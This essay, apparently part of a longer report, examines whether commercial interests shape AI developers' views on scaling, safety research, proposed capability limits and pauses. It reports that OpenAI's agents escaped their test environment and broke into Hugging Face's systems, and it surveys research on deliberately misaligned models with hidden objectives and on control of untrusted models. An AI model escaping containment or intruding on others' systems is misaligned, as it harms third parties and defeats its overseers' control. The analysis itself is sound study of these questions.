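In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Patel, Dean and Shazeer described how they came to believe in scaling. In the early 2010s, Dean's team trained a neural network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores. The network was about 50 times bigger than any before it. Without labels, it developed a unit that responded to cats. It also improved on the best results in a large image-recognition test by 60%. Dean concluded that his team should keep making networks bigger. Shazeer was drawn to language because predicting the next word is a simple task with almost unlimited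 training data, and because a program that did it extremely well could do nearly anything else.

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next word, and found that with the best use of computing power C it followed

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

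Under this formula, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. The relationship had held over a huge range of sizes, so a developer could forecast the loss of a model it had not yet built. Several of the researchers left to found Anthropic the following year.

Developers can't infer from a lower loss what the next model will be able to do. A drop from 2.2 to 2.0 might mean slightly smoother sentences or the ability to write working software. Developers had to judge what the improvement would mean, and their critics disagreed with those judgments.

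### What the critics predicted

In a January 2022 podcast, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table will move if you push the table. He said that no text explains this, so even a model as advanced as a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. A year later he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. He favours world models, which learn, often from video, to predict how a situation will change and can use those predictions to plan.

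Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he wrote that larger models had not become trustworthy and that nobody should expect scaling alone to give them real understanding.

Sutskever's objection was narrower, and more striking because he had helped so much to start the bet on scaling. In December 2024 he told a conference that the first stage of training, in which models learn from text, would end in its current form because there is only one internet to learn from. In November 2025 he said that an age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025, and that new ideas would now matter more because today's models generalise far worse than people do.

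Developers often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods which make use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But in September 2025 he said that large language models were the wrong way to apply the lesson, because they imitate what people write and do not learn continually from the consequences of their actions.

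These doubts were common. In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. Many of them had their own interest in the answer, since academics can't afford to train the largest models and their skills lose value if size matters most.

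The best-known critics have more direct stakes. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build world models. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which has much less computing power than OpenAI and therefore needs investors to believe that ideas matter more than size. Sutton works with Keen Technologies, a start-up that pursues the kind of learning he advocates. Marcus has founded two AI companies and built his public reputation largely on this argument. However, LeCun made his early predictions while Meta was spending heavily on language models, so they suited his own research programme but not his employer.

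### What the models had done by December 2026

Language models trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning have since solved problems that many mathematicians did not expect to see solved in their lifetimes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists six months of results. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur.

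The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs within a day, and it passed.

These results settle some of the arguments. Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was wrong if it meant that progress would soon stall. LeCun was wrong about the table, since models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The claim that language models could only recombine familiar text, and would never sustain a long original argument, was also wrong.

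People with no obvious stake also underestimated the models. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Developers who were optimistic about their own method were closer to the truth on this question than these well-informed observers.

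The proof leaves other objections unanswered. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A proof can't test Sutton's claim about continual learning or most of what LeCun has said about the physical world. Marcus can fairly point out that Lean is a symbolic system, so the proof came from a neural network working with the kind of tool he recommends. But the network still had to find the argument, which he doubted it could do.

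The AAAI survey's question also remains open, partly because there is no agreement on when AI will count as general and the meaning of "current approaches" keeps changing. Dean said that the improvement from one generation of models to the next owed at least as much to better algorithms, architectures and data as to more hardware. Brin went further, saying that algorithmic progress had outpaced scaling over the past decade or so. If they are right, Sutskever's emphasis on new ideas was sound, and the progress came from large neural networks combined with many inventions. A respondent in March 2025 who meant that size alone wouldn't be enough may be right even if a descendant of today's models reaches general intelligence.

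The timing suggests that the developers' confidence did not begin as motivated belief. Dean's team had its cat result and OpenAI had its scaling formula years before the largest contracts, and the formula's predictions could have failed. As with Altman's 2015 email, this evidence does not show whether a commercial stake acquired later now sustains the belief.

### DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model

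A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward the steps that lead to correct results. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for o1. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

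The established developers praised R1 but denied that it changed their plans. Sam Altman called it impressive and added that computing power mattered more than ever. Pichai said DeepSeek had done "good work", according to an ITPro headline. Amodei argued in an essay that month that training costs were falling several-fold every year anyway. He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for less money, but nowhere near the tiny fraction of the cost that people were quoting. DeepSeek's widely repeated figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1, not earlier experiments or staff. In the same essay, Amodei called for strict controls on chip exports to China, which would also hold back a competitor.

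The established developers then adapted to R1's lower price. Eleven days after R1 appeared, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $4.40 per million tokens. OpenAI had announced the model in December, so R1 can't have been the reason for building it. Altman conceded at the time that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, and in August 2025 the company published two models that anyone could download. Spending on data centres kept rising. Alphabet planned to invest about $75 billion in 2025, and its plan for 2026 is more than two and a half times as large.

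Developers and their suppliers justified buying more chips by arguing that cheaper AI would get so much more use that total demand for chips would grow. This conclusion was very convenient for them, and the argument deserves suspicion because an expensive R1 would also have been a reason to buy more chips. In this case, however, Anthropic's rapid growth and its costly short-term contracts for computing power support the argument.

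However, R1 is weak evidence about how incumbents treat a rival paradigm, because it belonged to their own. It was a transformer that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning on Nvidia chips. The established firms could copy whatever was new in it within weeks and run the resulting models in their existing data centres, so for them it was closer to what Christensen called a sustaining innovation.

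### An uneven contest

The success of scaling looks less conclusive if its competitors never had a proper chance. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker worked at Google when she wrote the essay and has since founded a start-up that bets against ever-larger models.

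Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications that large networks need, and the dominant programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited symbolic AI. Neural networks became practical only when researchers borrowed graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google's network for recognising cats needed 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

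Today's chips favour standard neural networks, which once lost out to rival approaches. Hooker describes capsule networks, an attempt to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects and with how parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their unusual operations are very slow on the specialised chips that AI developers buy. A developer could therefore run what it considers a fair test of capsule networks and find them hopeless, even though the result would reflect the chips as much as the idea.

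Shazeer and Dean, who helped build the winning paradigm, agree with much of this. Shazeer told Patel that "the algorithms are following the hardware". On modern chips, arithmetic takes much less time and energy than moving data. Matrix multiplication is ideal for such chips because multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but moves only about three million numbers. Dean said that if memory had become cheap instead of arithmetic, AI would rely much more on looking things up in very large memories. Part of the winning paradigm's advantage comes from physics, so a change in corporate attitudes would not remove that part.

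A lack of funding can hide a good idea as effectively as unsuitable hardware can. Suppose a rival method follows the same scaling formula as today's models but has a 20% lower loss at any given level of computing power. If its inventors can afford only a thousandth of the incumbent's computing power, its loss will be about 13% higher than the incumbent's. An honest reviewer who compares the two finished models would then judge the better method to be worse.

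The leading developers do have a remedy for this. Dean recommended testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and enlarging the promising ones, which compares every idea on equal terms. This works for methods that show their advantage early, but a research manager using small trials in 1990 would have dropped neural networks. Dean trained them on 32 processors that year for his undergraduate thesis and expected great things. They turned out to need about a million times more computing power to handle real problems.

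Universities lack the computing power for the larger trial, though Jennifer Widom, Stanford's engineering dean, said at Brin's talk that the shortage pushes researchers to do more with less. Brin thought companies might be reluctant to pursue ideas that need a decade of research. If both are right, it is unclear who would develop an idea that needs ten years and a giant data centre.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can design algorithms for chips that don't exist yet and so create a market for them. Shazeer described why this is hard in practice, using lower-precision arithmetic as an example. Chip designers ask the people writing today's algorithms what they want, and those people say they don't want the irritation. Google overcame this by having both groups design together, which a small company with an unusual idea can rarely do.

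### How narrow the research is

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the range of topics in AI papers and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies covered fewer topics than academic research but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods and on AI's effects on society.

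This confirms part of the complaint about an uneven contest, but it can't show that the companies were wrong, because firms that had correctly identified the best method in 2020 would also have published on fewer topics. The companies' influence on academics is more worrying, because if academics follow the companies' lead, fewer people will be able to discover any mistake the companies have made.

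In a 2023 paper in Science, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured resources instead of topics. They reported that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' dominance has therefore grown since the period Klinger and colleagues mostly covered. Topic counts have also become a poorer guide to what companies work on, because the leading developers now keep much of their research secret.

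Incumbents do fund rival paradigms. Google DeepMind has built the Genie world models, which generate scenes a user can move around in, and Meta developed LeCun's approach for years before he left. Alphabet and Nvidia both invested in Sutskever's company. These are reasonable hedges for firms unsure which method will win, though some of the money may be meant to pre-empt rivals, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model.

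Critics have named diffusion language models as likely to be held back by current hardware. These models start with noise or blanks and refine a whole passage in several steps, whereas today's standard models write one token at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for standard transformers could lead the industry to neglect text diffusion even if it is better in the long run. But in May 2025 Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, which produced more than a thousand tokens a second on existing hardware. Diffusion models also rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so current chips handicap them much less than they do capsule networks.

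Google has also run something close to a fair contest between paradigms. In July 2024, its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry systems, which combine neural networks with formal symbolic reasoning, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Gemini that worked entirely in ordinary language solved five of that year's six. The problems differed, and Google had surely spent far more on Gemini over its lifetime, but it had built all three systems and had no obvious reason to want the hybrid approach to lose.

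No leading developer publishes what it spends on each method, so the size of these hedges is unknown. The amounts raised by independent challengers give some idea of the imbalance. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025, and LeCun's company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Alphabet's capital spending exceeds that combined total roughly every week.

The people making these decisions also change. Dean left Google in August 2026 with several other prominent researchers, and Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind's staff wondered whether power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. If it is, managers closer to the advertising and cloud businesses will decide how much of Google's computing capacity goes to methods that might make its data centres less valuable.

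## How AI developers have judged safety approaches

AI developers don't publish what they spend on each kind of safety research, so their papers are the best public evidence of which kinds they think are worthwhile. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published between January 2022 and July 2024, into research areas. They also considered what a company would gain from research in each area and predicted how companies' interest in it would change.

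| Area of research | Papers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Stays well studied |
| Interpretability | 19 | Stays well studied |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays well studied |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Stays well studied |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | Stays neglected |
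| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | Stays neglected |
| Risks from many interacting AI systems | 0 | Stays neglected |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Grows somewhat |

Human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. Interpretability, which tries to work out what a network has learned from its internal numbers, accounted for 24%. Safety by design, which looks for alternatives to today's neural networks that would be easier to prove safe, accounted for 3%. Researchers who build deliberately misaligned models might, for example, train a model to deceive and then check whether safety training removes the deception. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if its developer can't trust it, perhaps by having a weaker model check the code it writes.

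Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial incentives for safety research: improving a company's reputation with customers and recruits, helping it comply with regulation, and making its product more useful. Research on human feedback does all three. Research on deliberately misaligned models does very little for the product, and it can alarm the public and give lawmakers a reason to act. It also leaves a record that the company knew about a danger, which could count against it in a negligence case. Failures that involve several companies' systems are hard to blame on any one company, so each has less reason to study them. Safety by design takes years and may produce less capable systems than those already on sale.

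Interpretability fits this account less well because its commercial benefits are indirect and customers rarely notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's history and values might explain this work better than incentives that every company shares.

### How the predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues' prediction about deliberately misaligned models was wrong. They thought Anthropic, which pioneered such work, might continue it against its incentives, but they did not expect the same of its competitors. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described training a model to pursue a hidden objective, which other teams then tried to discover. That June, OpenAI researchers published work on how training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely. In December 2026, researchers from both companies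 helped write Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which sets out a way to measure which training pressures make misaligned traits more common.

Delaney and colleagues were partly right about interacting systems. Their count of zero understated the work even at the time, because their search rules missed multi-agent tests that DeepMind had published. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers also published a safety framework for the possibility that general intelligence emerges from many cooperating agents. By then companies were selling agents, so failures between agents were becoming defects in their own products. This changed the companies' incentive, as Delaney and colleagues had suggested might happen.

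Safety by design remains neglected, and none of the three companies has based a leading model on it. The obstacles are technical as well as commercial. AI can now write enormous computer-checked proofs, but a proof of safety would also need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has for a general-purpose assistant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no AI product to protect, moved away from its own foundational research in this area because it doubted that results would come in time, but a British government agency put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Since people without a commercial stake disagree about this approach, a company's decision not to pursue it is weak evidence of bias.

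Commercial incentives therefore predicted the companies' choices only moderately well. Measuring how well would require a new count of papers, and such counts can easily mislead. Anthropic posts much of its alignment work on a separate website, so a count of only its main research page may show a decline in safety work that didn't happen. Companies also keep some safety research secret for good reasons, such as to avoid showing attackers how to defeat a safeguard.

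Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might prefer to develop safety tests themselves in order to shape them, and might end up with tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. This concern is harder to check by counting papers, because companies do plenty of research on safety tests, and in that case a company that underrated testing would still publish a lot about it.

### A gap of two percentage points

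Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at harm from AI products already in use. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They then searched the whole collection for words connected with high-stakes problems in deployed systems. After dividing jointly written papers among the institutions, they found such words in 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578).

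They concluded that companies severely neglect these problems and cited commercial incentives as one cause. But the difference is small. At the universities' rate, companies would have published about 26 more papers in total over five years. A gap of this size would appear by chance roughly 2% of the time, so it is probably real, but it has many possible explanations. The results for individual subjects are more informative than the total.

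| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

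Companies gave false answers twice the share of attention that universities did, which fits the usefulness incentive because companies must fix this problem to sell their products. The shares are about equal for persuasion, copyright and auditing, which are presumably the first subjects a company would avoid if it wanted to avoid embarrassment. The gap comes mostly from medicine, finance and misinformation. Universities have medical schools, business schools and social scientists, which could explain the gap without commercial motives.

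Strauss and colleagues also found that 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. They blame part of the companies' neglect of everyday harms on a preoccupation with human extinction. If they are right, that part of the neglect is closer to a selection effect than to financial bias, because people worried about extinction would favour the same research even if they owned no shares.

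The neglect may still matter more at companies. Neither group had published anything on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, but only the companies have the conversation records needed to study these properly. They also have a legal reason to keep their findings private, since the same records could help someone sue them. A company might know a great deal about how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers and publish nothing, and in a count of papers it would look the same as a company that had never studied the question.

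### Underinvestment without a mistake

A developer can also spend too little on safety even when it judges the danger correctly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies do any further safety training they want, then compete for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency pays for the damage.

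More training reduces the number of accidents, but by less and less. Tsoy writes each agency's cost of serving a customer as

c = a + b/N^β,

where N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much imperfect training adds, and β sets how quickly extra data removes that addition. The supplier gains from safer training only through the fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit.

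Suppose, as a simplified example, that extra training would cost the supplier 60 and save its customers 100. If the supplier can collect half of that saving through bargaining, it would spend 60 to earn 50, so it declines, although the industry as a whole would have gained 40. This happens even though everyone in the example has correct beliefs about the danger. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain is taken from its rivals.

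The model assumes that accidents neither damage the supplier's reputation nor make it liable, although Tsoy reports similar results when it is liable. It covers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophes. The bargaining problem would presumably be worse for a catastrophe, since most of the people harmed would never have bargained with the supplier. If the bargaining problem is the main reason for low spending, persuading developers that they are wrong about safety would accomplish very little. Requiring a minimum level of safety raises spending in the model, though a very strict rule could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

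### OpenAI's proposed limits

Proposals that would hold back developers' main products test their judgment more strongly than research topics do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made such a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They wanted leading developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people, and to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

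The suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, researchers note the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, the same quantity as in the scaling formula, and then calculate

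perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Developers measure them after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki expected important new abilities to appear when log-perplexity (the loss) reached about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage of the proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

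Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this a real sacrifice by OpenAI and called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, which it did four days later.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and several objections to using loss as a limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, knows the measure well because he helped discover the scaling formula. He called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he wanted any complete system of limits to address the drawbacks of using loss.

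One drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own numbers show. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more useful. A limit on loss would have done almost nothing to slow OpenAI then. It would do more now, because OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3.

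Kaplan also expected a limit on the first stage of training to lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. He thought they could spend the wait inventing better training methods to use once the limit rose. He also thought the measure was easy to game.

Outsiders had already made much the same objections. Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave an example of how the measure could be gamed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every word that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They also thought that today's models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Pachocki acknowledged in the essay that the measure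 misses later training, is hard to compare between companies and is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

These objections therefore don't depend on Anthropic's interests. But Larsen and colleagues, who work for a forecasting group rather than a developer, still favoured the proposal. They argued that a limit covering only part of training is incomplete, but that developers could extend it later. They accepted that unused inventions would make progress faster once the limit rose, but thought the delay might be worth that. They wanted outside auditors to check for gaming and preferred a version that also restricted research into better training methods. Kaplan and these outsiders agree on most of the facts. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a flawed limit now is better than a more complete one later, and a developer's stake could more easily affect its judgment on that question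 than its judgment of the facts.

### Whom the limits would favour

A limit on loss per token could make one company stop before another solely because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Anthropic would therefore have to stop first if the two companies' models predicted text equally well. Suppose two models each predict a passage with a total loss of 104. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 180, its loss per token is 0.58. A rule that companies must stop once loss falls below 0.70 per token would stop the second company but not the first, although neither model is better.

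Researchers can avoid this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test passages. OpenAI's support for such a correction would be a small but useful sign of good faith.

Even a fair measure of loss would favour companies that are good at reinforcement learning, since they could keep improving. A limit on overall capability would bind whichever company had the strongest model. A limit based on tests for particular dangerous abilities would give more influence to whoever designed the tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but didn't name a concrete alternative to perplexity. Alphabet could tolerate almost any of these limits better than the other two companies, because it has large businesses that don't depend on the next model.

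OpenAI made its proposal when its sales had stopped growing and its latest model had disappointed customers, so it may have had less to lose from a slowdown than Anthropic did. But OpenAI also has to convince investors that its enormous computing plans will pay off, and Pachocki's figures show a large improvement in an unreleased model, so stopping there would mean giving up something valuable. So far OpenAI has given up only some secrecy, and it won't have to give up anything more until it agrees to a numerical limit. The proposal also doesn't specify who would decide whether a developer has reached that limit.

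Brockman's political spending is another reason for caution. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he was a leading donor to Leading the Future, which lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. A person can support one rule and oppose others without contradiction, and one campaigner for AI regulation told Fortune that OpenAI's recent policy ideas were a real improvement. But it would be a bad sign if the group fought a law with the same limits Brockman had asked developers to adopt voluntarily.

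### AI that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more radical change in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argued against building powerful AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, and recommended a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. One part would generate theories to explain the system's observations, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to resist being switched off.

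The same system could act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was below a set threshold. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

The leading developers have responded to non-agentic AI mainly through what they build. They sell agents that write software and run long tasks with little supervision, and they would lose much of that revenue if they sold only systems that answer questions. Delaney and colleagues described this conflict when they considered research on power-seeking. Much of AI's expected economic value comes from persistent pursuit of goals, the same tendency that worries safety researchers. If commercial interests biased developers' judgment of any safety approach, non-agentic AI would be a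 strong candidate.

There are still good objections to the Scientist AI proposal. If someone repeatedly asks a prediction system which action would best achieve a goal, and a simple program carries out the answers, the combination is an agent. A Scientist AI might also learn more slowly than an agent, because scientists learn a lot by running experiments. And a company that sold only advice would lose customers to one that sold finished work. The independent writer Gwern Branwen made versions of these arguments in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, years before anyone had a business selling language-model agents, so today's revenue did not shape their technical content.

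The argument about losing customers is different, because developers who make it concede that the safer system might work. It explains why no company would switch alone, but it isn't a reason to oppose a rule that applied to all of them. These objections are also weak against the guardrail, which would let companies keep selling agents. The guardrail's main difficulty is technical, because it would have to recognise harmful plans by an agent that might be more capable than it is. Developers already use separate models to screen requests and monitor agents, so they have accepted a modest version of the idea where it helps them sell the product. That fits the pattern of overrating safety methods that help sales and underrating those that reduce them, but a company with accurate beliefs would behave the same way.

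Bengio has a stake too, since his reputation and his organisation's funding now depend partly on non-agentic AI being both possible and necessary. His proposal deserves the same scrutiny as the developers' objections. He can't yet point to a non-agentic system as capable as the leading agents.

### Pauses and bans

In March 2023, an open letter called on developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers carried on, and Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In October 2025, another statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The heads of the leading developers did not sign it. Supporters of a halt argue that a network's behaviour emerges from its training, so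 engineers have no program to read and correct. They also argue that alignment research is not on course to solve this problem before superintelligence arrives.

Developers usually reply that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. By 2026, some were asking for a way to stop together. The Decoder reported that Altman and Pachocki wanted an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary.

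This combination can be sincere and still suit the companies. Suppose two developers each earn 60 from their current models, and training the next one costs 40. If only one developer trains a new model, it takes 50 in sales from the other. If both do, their sales stay the same. The table shows what one developer earns.

| | Rival stops | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 60 | 10 |
| **Train** | 70 | 20 |

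Each company does better by training its next model, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither did. They would therefore refuse to stop alone but welcome a rule that stopped both. The example leaves out the growth that new models would bring to the whole market, which is what the companies' investors are paying for. If that growth is large enough, the companies would rather both train than both stop. Support for a common limit is good evidence against a commercial motive only if the limit would cost the developer more than it saves.

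A ban would clearly cost developers more, because it would rule out, perhaps permanently, the product that justifies much of their valuations. Like a ban, OpenAI's proposal would forbid developers to go further until a safety condition is met. But the 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence from the start and let scientists and the public decide when the prohibition ends, while OpenAI's proposal would let development continue up to a limit that the developers negotiate. Someone who thought alignment was nearly solved could reasonably prefer OpenAI's proposal, but that preference is harder to justify for someone who agrees with Pachocki about the state of the field.

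In a September essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no company's alignment or monitoring was yet good enough to justify continuing at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused parts of its most advanced development in August, after its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So a leading developer can pause some of its work without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly and after an embarrassing accident.

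Developers have a better argument against a ban that can't be verified, which is that careful companies would obey it while others could break it in secret. The argument holds no matter who makes it, but it is weaker if inspectors could easily detect large training runs. A developer that sincerely believed it would have good reason to help design the inspections.

### A promise that became conditional

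Anthropic's changing commitments illustrate the argument about rivals. In its early days, many people understood that Anthropic would avoid advancing AI's abilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor, left a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never firmly promised this in public. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models.

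Anthropic's written policy, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was firmer. It committed the company not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger until it had matching safeguards, and to pause if necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The promise to hold back became much more conditional and depended partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. Kaplan defended the change by arguing that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead.

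Anthropic also had careless competitors in 2023, so this reason would have been just as good when it made the original promise. But the promise was easy to keep then, since no model was close to the most dangerous levels, and keeping it was becoming harder by 2026. Anthropic's judgment seems to have shifted with what it stood to lose. Anthropic can reply that it had hoped its policy would lead to similar commitments from others and then to laws. Other developers did publish comparable policies, but strong laws did not follow, so by 2026 Anthropic had learned something about what its example could achieve. These explanations may both be true, but if Anthropic expected in 2023 to drop its promise if others didn't follow, it could have said so then.

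OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to allow weaker requirements, subject to several conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revision also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked dangers, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. Strauss and colleagues' count suggests that little published research existed to support a decision either way.

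If every developer's policy has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless release can weaken safeguards at all of them without any company breaking its own policy. A common limit enforced by an outside body would prevent this, which is a reason to take the 2026 proposals seriously even if they are convenient for the companies making them.

### Admissions against interest

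Some of the strongest evidence against bias comes from developers and their staff. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic sells Claude as trustworthy, so it has no obvious commercial reason to publish this. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned AI, although it had a reason to want investors to think otherwise.

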